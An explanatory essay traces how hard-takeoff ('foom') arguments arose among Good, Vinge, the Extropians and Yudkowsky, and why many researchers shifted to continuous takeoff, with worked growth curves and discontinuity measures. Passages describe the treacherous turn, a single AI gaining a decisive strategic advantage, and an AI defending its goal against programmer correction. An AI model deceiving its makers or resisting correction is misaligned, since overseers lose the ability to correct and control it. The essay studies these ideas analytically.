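# Hard takeoff in AI risk arguments: how it became the default and why many researchers moved to continuous takeoff

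## What "takeoff" means in arguments about AI

In arguments about AI, takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Early arguments that AI could destroy humanity usually assumed that a single AI system, inside a single project, would improve itself from roughly human level to overwhelming superiority within hours to months. People called this a hard takeoff, or "foom". In the late 2010s, many researchers who worried about AI came to expect a series of systems instead, each only somewhat better than the one before. Many of them still regarded AI as a threat to human survival.

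*1.6 Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, distinguishes timelines, which concern when powerful AI will arrive, from takeoff, which concerns what happens afterwards. Someone can expect human-level AI in 2060 and a takeoff of one week, or human-level AI in 2030 and a takeoff of twenty years.

The start of a takeoff is vaguely defined. Contributors to LessWrong, a discussion site that has hosted much of this argument, define takeoff as a process that runs from "a certain threshold of capability", often human level, to a superintelligence able to control the fate of civilization. An older version of the same entry, *AI takeoff*, defined takeoff as a point in the future. An AI might prove theorems better than any mathematician and still be hopeless at running a small office for a week, so two observers could date the start of the same takeoff years apart. AI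 Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concedes that the criteria for a takeoff having happened are "generally ambiguous".

The older vocabulary divides takeoffs into hard and soft. A hard takeoff, in the LessWrong entry, lasts minutes, days or months. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades, perhaps because the learning algorithm needs more hardware than anyone has, or because the AI can learn from events in the world only as fast as they happen. The usual example of a soft takeoff is industrialisation. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, and after some decades the world was different, though nobody could name the moment when it had industrialised.

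These words come from a small set of overlapping communities. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond the present limits of body and mind. The Extropians were a transhumanist circle with a busy mailing list in the 1990s. One of them coined the name "Singularitarians" in 1991 for people who expected greater-than-human intelligence, and Singularitarians came to see it as their job to help bring it about safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, where both wrote, and MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). LessWrong grew out of that blog and its readers in 2009.

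### Duration, continuity and locality

The LessWrong entry calls a hard takeoff fast, abrupt and local. Each of those adjectives answers a different question.

- Duration: how much calendar time passes between human-level AI and AI far beyond it?
- Continuity: is each new system about as good as the earlier trend would have led one to expect, or does some system land far above the trend?
- Locality: does one project or system gain most of the new ability, or does the ability spread through the world economy?

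Hard takeoff is short, discontinuous and local. Soft takeoff is long and involves much of society, and people usually imagine it as continuous too. These properties can also combine in other ways. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* tries to distinguish discontinuous progress from progress that is continuous but very fast, which people often conflate.

Two hypothetical curves show the difference. Each tracks a single score for how much useful research an AI system can do, with human level set at 1.

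On the accelerating curve, the score doubles in 12 months, doubles again in 6, then in 3, then in a month and a half, and so on, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. After *t* months the score is

score = 24 / (24 − *t*)

which gives 2 at month 12, 4 at month 18 and 8 at month 21. The tenth doubling, to 1,024, comes less than a day before month 24. (The formula goes to infinity at month 24. A real curve would have to flatten somewhere.) This takeoff is over in two years, and most of it happens in the last three months. Yet no system on the curve comes out of nowhere. For every system that scores 500 there was one that scored 499 a little earlier.

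On the step curve, the score grows by one per cent a year for ten years and reaches 1.1. Then a laboratory releases a system that scores 30, a gain that would have taken about 330 years at the old rate. Growth then returns to one per cent a year, and the score needs roughly another 350 years to pass 1,000, so the takeoff lasts for centuries despite the enormous jump.

So whether a takeoff is fast is a separate question from whether it contains a jump. The step curve is an implausible forecast, but many researchers now take something close to the accelerating curve seriously, and neither "hard" nor "soft" describes it. "Slow" is little clearer, because writers define it differently. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), classifies takeoffs by duration alone, as Katja Grace explains in the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano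 defines a slow takeoff by the order in which doublings of world output arrive, so a takeoff of only a few years could count as slow.

The standard explanation for why doubling times would shrink is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the abilities it uses to improve itself. If each round of improvement makes the next one quicker, the result is an intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence grows at an accelerating rate because machines design better machines. Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an explosion. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, but human effort still set the pace for most of that time.

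Recursive self-improvement by itself produces an accelerating curve, although people have often cited it as the reason to expect a jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews arguments about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work). It says that a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, but that it would look much like one to the people living through it if growth became fast enough soon enough.

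### What counts as a jump

In mathematics, a function is continuous if its graph has no breaks. *continuity assumptions*, a short essay on disagreements about AI safety, compares a picture of a step function, which has a break, with one of a cliff so steep that it looks like a step from far away but is an unbroken line when seen up close.

Most people who speak of continuous takeoff mean that progress stays close to the existing trend. A discontinuity is an advance that lands well above what extending the trend would have predicted. People use the terms this way because they want to know whether they could have seen the next system coming. The mathematical sense of "continuous" would be little help with that. An AI that improved a thousandfold in one afternoon could still trace an unbroken line on a graph, while even unremarkable progress looks like a staircase because companies release AI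 systems in numbered versions.

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in progress by calculating how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce an improvement, then subtracting the years it actually took. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology at 600 units that has been gaining 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers recorded anything above ten years as a discontinuity and called anything above a hundred large. By this measure, the best chess program of 2007 was a little over five years ahead of its trend.

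The step curve passes this test easily. For the accelerating curve, the result depends on which trend one extends. If each doubling is compared with the one just before it, no large jump appears. The doubling that ended at month 18 took six months where the previous pace implied twelve, so it came six months early, and the next one came three months early. But a forecaster who had looked only at the first year and assumed one doubling a year from then on would expect a score of about 4 at the end of the second year, when the system would actually score over 1,000. AI Impacts acknowledges that its researchers picked the trend by judgement, generally choosing a straight line or a steady exponential unless the data clearly had some other shape.

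The answer also depends on what one measures. AI Impacts gives the example of the cotton gin, the machine that pulls seeds out of cotton fibre. A better gin might raise the amount of cotton cleaned per worker per day, lower the cost of a dollar's worth of clean cotton, change the number of injuries, or shift the price of cotton itself, and there is no reason to expect all of these to jump together. Similarly, a new AI model might score far higher than earlier ones on a mathematics test while the cost of running an accounts department hardly changes and world output changes even less. Two people who disagree about whether AI progress is continuous may therefore be measuring different things.

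Some jumps are guaranteed and therefore uninformative. AI Impacts points out that the number of scooters of a given brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which is more progress than in all of earlier history, and its researchers exclude such cases. The number of AI systems that can do everything a human researcher does will also go from zero to one in a day, if it ever does, however gradual the approach. Talk of "the first AGI" can therefore make gradual progress sound discontinuous. To judge whether there was a real jump, we need to know how good the second-best system was the day before.

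### One project or the whole economy

Locality tends to come up together with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to take control of the world. (AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* uses a stricter definition, control of most of the resources of the universe.) A jump could produce such a lead because whoever builds the system that scores 30 is, for a while, the only one who has one. AI Impacts suggests that a decisive strategic advantage "arguably" requires some large discontinuity.

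The accelerating curve gives some reason to doubt that. Put two projects on it, with the follower always exactly three months behind the leader.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.5 times |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 5.3 | 3 times |
| just under 24 | 1,024 | 7.9 | 129 times |

Neither project jumps above the curve, and the follower stays three months behind throughout. That lag matters very little at the start but may be decisive at the end. The table assumes that the lag is fixed, but followers could shorten it by copying published methods, hiring away staff, stealing the model or paying to use it. A jump doesn't guarantee a local takeoff either. If the laboratory with the step-curve system sold access to everyone the next morning, much of the gain would end up elsewhere. Still,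 even when progress is continuous, a short takeoff and a local one each make the other more likely, which is partly why people found the two claims hard to separate.

### Why it matters for safety

Engineers learn much of what they know about safety from smaller failures. In a discontinuous takeoff, the first AI able to do irreparable damage would have no slightly weaker predecessor whose faults had already shown up, so its makers would have to make it safe on the first try.

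If progress is continuous, powerful AI systems will have weaker predecessors. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which attempts to reconstruct the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy, argues that developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and that this favours continuity even when takeoff is fairly quick. It also acknowledges the drawback that a slow, continuous takeoff probably puts powerful models into more hands than a sudden one would.

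Duration also matters because people need time to act on what they have learned. On the accelerating curve, the system that scores 8 is a fair warning about the system that scores 16, but it comes only six weeks ahead, and the next warning comes only three weeks ahead, which is too little time for any legislature to act. Locality affects whether anyone else is still strong enough to stop a system that goes wrong.

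People disagree about how much a gradual takeoff would teach us. The main reason for doubt is the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong enough to win. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom illustrates this with a story that begins with years of gradual progress. Driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. Better systems have fewer such accidents, and the public wrongly concludes from this experience that smarter AI is safer AI. A research group then tests a new, more general system in a closed environment, finds it cooperative, and lets it out.

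Those who expect continuous takeoff reply that an AI good enough to deceive its makers would come after AIs that tried and got caught. That seems likely if systems vary and some act too early. The reply is less reassuring if an AI that cannot yet win recognizes this and waits.

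## Good, Vinge and the Extropians: the intelligence explosion before 2000

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War, gave the intelligence explosion its name. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for the argument. (Most of the paper is about neurons, memory and meaning.) Step by step, it goes like this:

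1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

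A machine that surpasses any one person at machine design might not start the loop. If a team of several hundred built the first machine, the machine would have to outdo the whole team to design a better one. Enough copies of it could probably do that, but copying isn't part of the argument.

"Unquestionably" is also too strong, because an explosion needs gains that don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 50% better, which designs one that is 25% better, which designs one that is 12.5% better, and so on. Every machine in the series designs a better one, as Good supposed, but none is more than about 2.4 times as good as the first.

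Good also left open how fast the loop would run. If each machine were twice as good as the last but took ten years to design and build, the tenth successor would be about a thousand times as good as the original. That would leave human intelligence far behind, but it would take a century, so it would be a soft takeoff.

The paper comes closest to making a claim about speed in a remark about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, twice the money would probably be enough to build an ultraintelligent one. This suggests that human level is not a natural stopping point, but Good was guessing about cost, and he gave no supporting argument or timetable.

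Good (1959) said more about speed in an earlier lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He said a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was close to a "critical size". If so, the world would go from having no good machines to having large numbers of superb ones after "only a very short transition period". The jump would come from crossing a size threshold, so the argument doesn't depend on machines improving machines. Good offered no evidence that such a threshold exists.

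Good wanted the transition to be longer. He told the IBM audience that work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers was especially important because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. So an early statement of the intelligence explosion already included a safety argument for slowing it down. Good was also unsure of the outcome. He opens the 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but soon admits that the machine's value might be negative.

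### Vinge gives the explosion a date and a pace

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, took up Good's argument at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because existing models of the future would break down at that point.

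Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might reach it on their own. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might work so closely with computers that the combination counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence with computers was very likely easier than building an AI from scratch, and that it was already happening without most of its developers noticing.

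Vinge argued from evolution that the Singularity would probably happen faster than any technical revolution so far. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speed would pull ahead of humans as humans had pulled ahead of animals, and they would create still more intelligent machines on a still shorter time scale. Vinge wrote that "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the Singularity arrived, we would be in the post-human era.

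The analogy supports expecting a large change in the pace of progress, but it doesn't show whether the change would take days or decades. The rise of humankind was quick by the standards of evolution and still took many thousands of years. Vinge acknowledged that he had only analogies to offer.

In the essay, Vinge expected machines to take over higher and higher level jobs, and ideas to spread faster and faster, in the years before the Singularity. He thought the last step would still come as a surprise, perhaps even to researchers who believed they were only adjusting some parameters. If computers were by then embedded everywhere and connected to each other, it might seem as if all our artifacts had woken up at once. Vinge expected a very fast takeoff, probably abrupt and possibly happening everywhere, but he didn't describe a single project taking over the world with no build-up beforehand.

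### The recursive Moore's law

In November 1996, Yudkowsky posted a short argument to the Extropians' mailing list in which he tried to replace the analogies with arithmetic. He started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, and loosely took it to mean that computing power doubles after every two years of research. Once computers as capable as human researchers do the research, he reasoned, each doubling should take two years of the computers' subjective time, and faster computers get through those two years in less calendar time.

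The first doubling after computers take over still takes two calendar years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next two years of thinking take one calendar year. The next take six months, then three months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and at the end of the fourth year computing power is infinite. This is the accelerating curve from the first section with different numbers. If *t* is the number of years since computers took over, then computing power at the end of each doubling is 4 / (4 − *t*) times what it was at the start. (The sum assumes that the researchers switch to faster computers only when a doubling is complete. If they upgraded continuously, they would reach infinity after 2 / ln 2 years, or about 2.9.)

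The projection is interesting even if computing power never becomes infinite. Ten doublings would make computers about a thousand times as powerful in just under four years, and the tenth would take less than a day and a half. Yudkowsky considered this projection pessimistic because the computers in it get faster but no better at thinking.

Hanson (1996) answered the same month with two lines, saying that "Computer power does not equal smartness" and that Yudkowsky would need a more detailed argument to show that computing power doubles every two subjective years.

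Both objections are good. A faster chip runs a bad program faster without improving it, so the claim that more computing power leads to better research needs separate support. Moore's law describes doublings over calendar time, in a period when a growing industry was hiring more engineers and building more expensive factories. It gives no reason to think that each doubling takes the same amount of thought, or that thought is all it takes.

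### The discussion of September 1998

Hanson later organised a fuller examination of Vinge's idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he says he invited 34 people to comment, including Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Eric Drexler, the main theorist of molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). Thirteen people sent comments, but none of these four did. Vinge replied, and everyone then argued on the Extropians' list for two weeks in September 1998.

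On the list, Hanson began with growth rates. He pointed out that history did not fit the idea that faster processors meant faster progress. Progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years although human brains ran at the same speed, and it had sped up little in the twentieth century despite enormous gains in computer processor speed.

Hal Finney, a programmer, partly defended Vinge. In *Singularity*, Finney (1998) suggested that the world still had too little computing power to make a visible difference. Within a few decades, he wrote, computers would account for most of the world's combined human and machine brainpower, and after that the total might grow to thousands, then millions, then billions of times humanity's own. If computers also had problem-solving methods as good as ours, the ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor.

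Hanson found this a plausible way to think about growth, but calculated that, at the existing pace of hardware improvement, the economy would double perhaps every two years. That is about 41% growth a year, far faster than any large economy has ever grown, yet he wasn't sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

#### Vinge's ranking

Vinge then divided the possibilities into no singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He also ranked some scenarios by likelihood, remarking that it was foolish to bet:

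1. A very hard takeoff in a finely distributed system, meaning one whose intelligence is spread over very many small computers.
2. No singularity, because people never get beyond present software engineering and can't manage the complexity of large systems.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", a scenario in which humanity and its machines grow into a single superorganism. Vinge expected Metaman to have a "gentle" takeoff.

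Vinge thought the likeliest hard takeoff would happen in a network, whereas later writers often assumed that a hard takeoff would involve one AI in one laboratory.

In the written replies, Vinge repeated that he expected a "superfast" transition, but he called a soft takeoff "ever so much safer" and said he hoped for one. He worried most about a hard takeoff during an arms race, with two states spying on each other's programmes and taking bigger and bigger risks in the final hours. He thought that could be an extinction event.

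Hanson was disappointed. He had assumed that Vinge had a specific analysis that people could test. He concluded instead that Vinge held dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast the change would come, but was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

#### What would count as an argument

That left Yudkowsky as the main defender of explosive growth, and he and Hanson disagreed about what a defence should look like. In *Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) considered Vinge's idea correct but too abstract to check. He thought rational debate needed a specific design for a "seed AI", his term for an AI built to understand and rewrite itself, so that people could argue about how that design would develop. Otherwise, he thought, they would only be trading analogies, with no way to settle the disagreement.

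Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, asked why, if as many experts believed in explosive growth (sudden, very rapid growth of the world economy) as Yudkowsky said, he could find no coherent, editorially reviewed analysis in favour of it. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't care about economic growth and was predicting something more concrete, a superintelligence with a billion times a human's raw power. Hanson pointed out that machines were already far faster than people at arithmetic, so "a billion times" needed a unit of measurement. He proposed the income that a thinker can earn by solving real problems. He also wanted Yudkowsky to put numbers on "rapidly" and "short time".

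Hanson had the stronger argument in this exchange. An AI design might one day show how quickly a particular system could improve, but no such design existed in 1998, and it is hard to hold forecasters accountable for a prediction that can't be tested until someone builds the machine. Still, Yudkowsky had a fair point about analogies. Economic history records what happens when humans do the research, and he and Hanson disagreed about whether it would still apply once humans no longer did.

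#### Hanson's counterexamples

The recursive Moore's law, which Yudkowsky had by then worked into an essay, was the closest thing to a coherent argument Hanson could find. He took it to mean that the doubling time of computer hardware depends on how much thinking goes into the work, and tried two versions of this claim.

If the thinking of all humanity counts, then the world's population had tripled since 1930, and the doubling time of computer hardware had not followed. Before that, humanity had grown for a very long time while computer hardware didn't improve at all. If only the thinking of hardware researchers counts, then their numbers had risen over half a century without a proportional change in the doubling time. Nor would anyone expect twice as many chip researchers next year to halve it. (Hanson had no figures for the number of researchers and asked whether anybody else did.)

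These examples are strong evidence against the idea that progress rises in proportion to the amount of thinking. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's model, in which the same researchers think faster. Some research has to happen in sequence, because researchers can't plan the next experiment until they understand the last one. Adding a thousand colleagues wouldn't shorten that sequence much. If everyone thought a thousand times faster, the thinking part would take a thousandth of the time, though the experiments would take as long as before.

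#### Yudkowsky's concession and estimate

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the model as an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument". He said it wasn't even plausible as a scenario, because nothing justified an endless series of equal doublings. He presented it as a minimum case that left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought, all of which he expected to make the real change sharper.

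He estimated that he could build an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years, given as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He thought the Singularity would follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later".

The slow end of the range, one year, is almost nine thousand times as long as the fast end, one hour, but it is still four times as fast as the recursive Moore's law. The post has no calculation connecting the estimate to that law. Yudkowsky said the estimate drew on an "amateur's grasp" of rapid manufacturing, a subject for which he relied on Drexler. So this early, explicit forecast of a hard takeoff rested heavily on nanotechnology and on Yudkowsky's confidence in his own ability to build the AI. In the forecast, a single dedicated project causes the change, which is much closer to the later idea of a local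 takeoff than Vinge's network was.

#### Explosive or merely exponential

Yudkowsky argued more generally that once technology can improve intelligence, progress feeds on itself, and that this positive feedback speeds it up enormously. But positive feedback can also produce just steady exponential growth, as it does in a savings account, where interest earns interest.

Damien Sullivan, another contributor to the list, made much the same objection, using chips as his example. Yudkowsky had described past progress as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds", but engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next one. That feedback loop was running in 1998, and it produced ordinary Moore's law. Sullivan expected computers to take over more of the work, but he asked whether the result would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential", and saw no reason why it would.

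The answer depends on what each doubling requires. The table starts from Yudkowsky's first doubling of 24 months and changes one assumption at a time. The last row borrows a possibility that Vinge raised without endorsing it, that the best software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of the hardware then adds a fixed amount to the researchers' speed. (The table takes that amount to be equal to their starting speed.)

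| Assumption | Months per doubling | Kind of growth | Time to 1,024 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling needs the same amount of thinking (Yudkowsky) | 24, 12, 6, 3, … | Infinite after 4 years | Just under 4 years |
| Each doubling needs twice as much thinking as the last | 24, 24, 24, 24, … | Exponential | 20 years |
| Each doubling also needs 3 months of manufacturing that thinking can't shorten | 24, 13.5, 8.3, 5.6, … | Settles into an exponential, doubling every 3 months | 6 years |
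| Each doubling adds a fixed amount to the researchers' speed | 24, 12, 8, 6, … | Keeps accelerating, but never infinite | 5.9 years |

Sullivan was right that a feedback loop doesn't have to explode. If chips get harder to improve as fast as the researchers speed up, the pace of doubling stays the same. But the table also suggests that the distinction between explosive and exponential growth isn't quite what matters, because exponential growth can also be fast. With three months of unavoidable manufacturing per doubling, computing power can't reach infinity in finite time, but it still grows a thousandfold in six years. None of the four cases contains a jump or comes anywhere near one hour.

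### How many transhumanists expected a hard takeoff

Yudkowsky objected to the suggestion that he was alone, telling Hanson that Moravec and Drexler were also "Strong Singularitarians" and that he couldn't think of a leading technologist in the field who had heard of the strong version and preferred the soft one. Peter McCluskey (1998), another of the thirteen commentators, doubted in *Singularity* that more than half a dozen people met Yudkowsky's criteria, and thought it quite possible that none of them knew of any informed disagreement. If Yudkowsky was counting more people than that, McCluskey argued, he was probably overlooking several who didn't believe in any kind of singularity.

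In any case, Yudkowsky's list of supporters was evidently less reliable than he thought, because Moravec was a doubtful ally. In the written replies, Vinge credited Moravec with a soft-takeoff scenario in which old-style humans keep the Earth and ruthless competition prevails everywhere else, though Moravec may have described this scenario without predicting it.

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, rejected hard takeoff. As Vinge summarised it, More disputed two assumptions: that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI, and that everything would then change within hours, days or at most a few weeks. More found human-level AI quite believable, unlike the audiences Vinge was used to, who doubted it was possible but accepted the rest of the argument. He argued that the world already contained plenty of human-level intelligence,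 and that cognitive scientists had not managed to raise it to a higher level. A superintelligence would also need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. He expected change to speed up, perhaps over years or decades, without a sudden break.

Vinge and Yudkowsky, two of the best-known voices in the discussion, thought a hard takeoff was likely. Finney defended parts of the case. Hanson, Sullivan and More disputed it, and More had as good a claim as anyone to speak for the Extropians. The sample is small and not random. A sceptic chose whom to invite, fewer than half of those invited replied, and people who post to a mailing list for two weeks tend to have strong opinions. We can't infer from it what the silent members thought, but it does show that hard takeoff was a prominent view among transhumanists in the 1990s, though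 not a consensus. The objections circulated as early as the prediction did, and when the Singularity Institute adopted the idea, it took one side in an argument already several years old.

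## Hard takeoff becomes the Singularity Institute's working assumption, 2000 to 2007

The Singularity Institute set out to build a superintelligence, so its founders needed some idea of what would happen once the machine began to improve itself. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, assumed that programmers would build a seed AI that would enhance itself until it could decide what to do next. By 2001 he was still predicting a hard takeoff, and he had also made it a design requirement that an AI stay safe through one.

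### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, explained why he expected a seed AI to behave unlike anything in history. He called human culture only weakly self-improving, because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge but leaves the brains that do the learning much the same. A seed AI would be strongly self-improving, because its discoveries would also improve the mind that makes the next discovery. This partly answers Sullivan's 1998 objection, since engineers who use chips to design better chips don't improve their own brains.

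Yudkowsky concluded only that the exponential growth of culture doesn't show that a seed AI would grow at least that fast at first, or that it would grow no faster later. He expected the early stages to be slow, and warned that recursive self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI". At first the AI would do no more than an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. Later it would improve a few of its own parts. After that it might take over a good share of the work, but the programmers would still supply nearly all the ideas.

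This forecast includes a long gradual stage. But most of it comes while the AI is well below human level, so people outside the project would gain little experience of powerful AI from it.

Yudkowsky also gave reasons to expect the growth to stay within one project. People cooperate because nobody can build one big human, he argued, whereas a project with a lot of hardware could put all of it into one AI. He pointed out that six humans have a fair advantage over one human, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. A project that showed an important result might also attract enough investment to give its AI hundreds of times as much computing power, even if the AI had not yet improved itself very much.

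### The toll bridge

The design requirement comes from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), a nearly book-length document that the Singularity Institute published that June. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for AI that benefits humans and continues to do so as it improves itself.

He began with a toll bridge. Someone who forecasts the bridge's revenue is being conservative if they assume half as many drivers as expected. An engineer is being conservative if they assume ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky thought that the same reversal applied to AI, and he set out the two kinds of caution side by side. In slightly shortened form:

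| Conservative for a forecaster | Conservative for the designer of a Friendly AI |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement is slow and needs human help or experience of the real world | The AI redesigns itself rapidly, and nobody can count on human input while it does |
| Takeoff needs nearly human-level intelligence | A self-modifying system without general intelligence can start the process |
| Slow takeoff: "months or years to transhumanity" | Hard takeoff: "weeks or hours to superintelligence" |
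| The AI must stay Friendly through minor changes to its mind | The AI must stay Friendly through drastic changes |
| AIs live within the world economy and the balance of power, and must cooperate with humans | The AI has its own advanced nanotechnology, so it has no need to cooperate |
| Someone can always pull the plug on the first version | The first version must reach transhumanity without a single unrecoverable error |

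Anyone who expects a takeoff of eighteen months belongs in the left-hand column, with the people who expect AI to be slow. The two columns also have different endpoints. Transhumanity means anything beyond human ability, which an AI might reach long before superintelligence, so the gap between the two schedules is even wider than it looks.

The right-hand column combines assumptions about speed and power. These are separate, since an AI could improve in a week and still have to buy electricity from someone. Yudkowsky's designer has to assume both that the AI is fast and that it doesn't depend on anyone else.

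Yudkowsky argued that the right-hand column was worth preparing for, even if it might be unlikely, because the stakes were so high. A traffic-control AI that goes wrong endangers a few million drivers and pedestrians, while an AI with advanced nanotechnology could affect billions of people and the whole future of humanity. With six billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of losing everyone is an expected loss of six million, so on a strictly arithmetical view it deserves about as much weight as the certain loss of a few million. Yudkowsky said he wasn't a strictly arithmetical utilitarian, but he thought the calculation showed that planners should consider the stakes as well as the odds.

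I think this is right as far as it goes, but it leaves out whether preparation helps.

Suppose a year's work would halve the danger from traffic AI but cut the danger from the extreme case by only one part in a thousand. The expected losses are equal, so the year spent on traffic AI does 500 times as much good. Yudkowsky conceded part of this. He wrote that engineers can always make assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible, and that if the system that takes off is stupid enough to begin with, perhaps no programming or training would survive the change.

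The bridge comparison also depends on the hard case covering the easy one. A minivan can cross a bridge built for tanks, and an AI that stays Friendly when it could do anything would probably stay Friendly while running traffic lights. But in a second table, Yudkowsky listed a single AI as the *nonconservative* assumption. The conservative one was many AIs with different goals, possibly evolving in competition, where one bad AI among millions could do severe damage. So his engineering rule supports preparing for a fast takeoff, but it gives no reason to prepare only for a takeoff by a single AI.

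### What Yudkowsky expected to happen

The assumption that takeoff would be local came from Yudkowsky's forecast. He wrote that he pictured an extremely powerful AI after an "ultrarapid takeoff" because he thought it "actually the most likely scenario", not only because it was the conservative assumption or had the highest stakes. His "default" scenario was a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and then develops nanotechnology as quickly as the physical steps allow. It would have, at least potentially, nearly absolute power over the physical world.

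One of Yudkowsky's reasons dated from the 1998 exchange, when he told the Extropians, in the post *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, that a seed AI would develop through "sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He thought steady progress was unlikely because each gain in intelligence either makes the AI efficient enough to keep the process going or doesn't. This argument supports an abrupt start but has little bearing on speed, and he allowed that people might be able to watch the snap "in slow motion".

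Another reason concerned hardware. *Creating Friendly AI* argued that a hard takeoff becomes possible when the AI has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting its own code. The longer researchers take to find the right design, the more computing power will be available when they do, and the faster the takeoff will be. That seems plausible if progress has been waiting on an idea while hardware accumulated, but much less so if researchers already use all the hardware they can afford, because then little is left for the AI to expand into.

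His argument about nanotechnology was weaker. He believed that an AI able to solve the protein folding problem could order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn it into proteins, obtaining nanotechnology in about the time the laboratories took to deliver. AI systems have since become very good at predicting how proteins fold, but nothing like the nanotechnology he expected has followed.

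The forecast and the design requirement support the same work, but evidence against a hard takeoff can show that the forecast is wrong while barely weakening the requirement. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of a hard takeoff at 70%, then studies the history of technology and lowers it to 5%. The researcher no longer expects a hard takeoff but has hardly any reason to change their engineering plans, since 5% is still fifty times the 0.1% in Yudkowsky's example.

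People can hold a worst-case assumption despite almost any evidence about what is likely, so the main danger is that it misdirects effort. Work on an AI that must be perfect on its first run takes time away from problems that a slower takeoff would bring, such as many companies releasing moderately dangerous systems over many years. If the hard takeoff never comes, people may not notice the misdirected effort.

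### Getting it right the first time

If takeoff might last only hours, developers can't plan to correct the AI as it happens. Yudkowsky therefore put the main safeguard in the AI's own goals, writing that "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost".

This didn't mean that the programmers had to make no mistakes. He considered programmer error nearly certain and wanted a design that could recover from it. The difficulty is that an AI with a fixed goal has a reason to defend that goal, even if the programmers wrote it down wrongly, because changing the goal would make the AI less likely to achieve it. Yudkowsky's solution went roughly like this:

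1. The AI treats its current goals as guesses about something outside itself, which it calls "Friendliness".
2. It treats what the programmers say as evidence about Friendliness, in the way that a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature.
3. When a programmer corrects it, the AI has learned something about what it was aiming at all along, so it has no reason to resist.
4. It also learns how the programmers came by their views, so that it can recognise when a statement came from a typing error, a false belief or a prejudice.

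The fourth step matters most in a hard takeoff. Beyond some point the AI could predict everything the programmers might say, so it would learn nothing new from their actual words. It would then have to act on the corrections they would have made for good reasons. Yudkowsky described this structure in detail, but he had no AI to test it on, and the document doesn't show that anyone could build one that worked this way.

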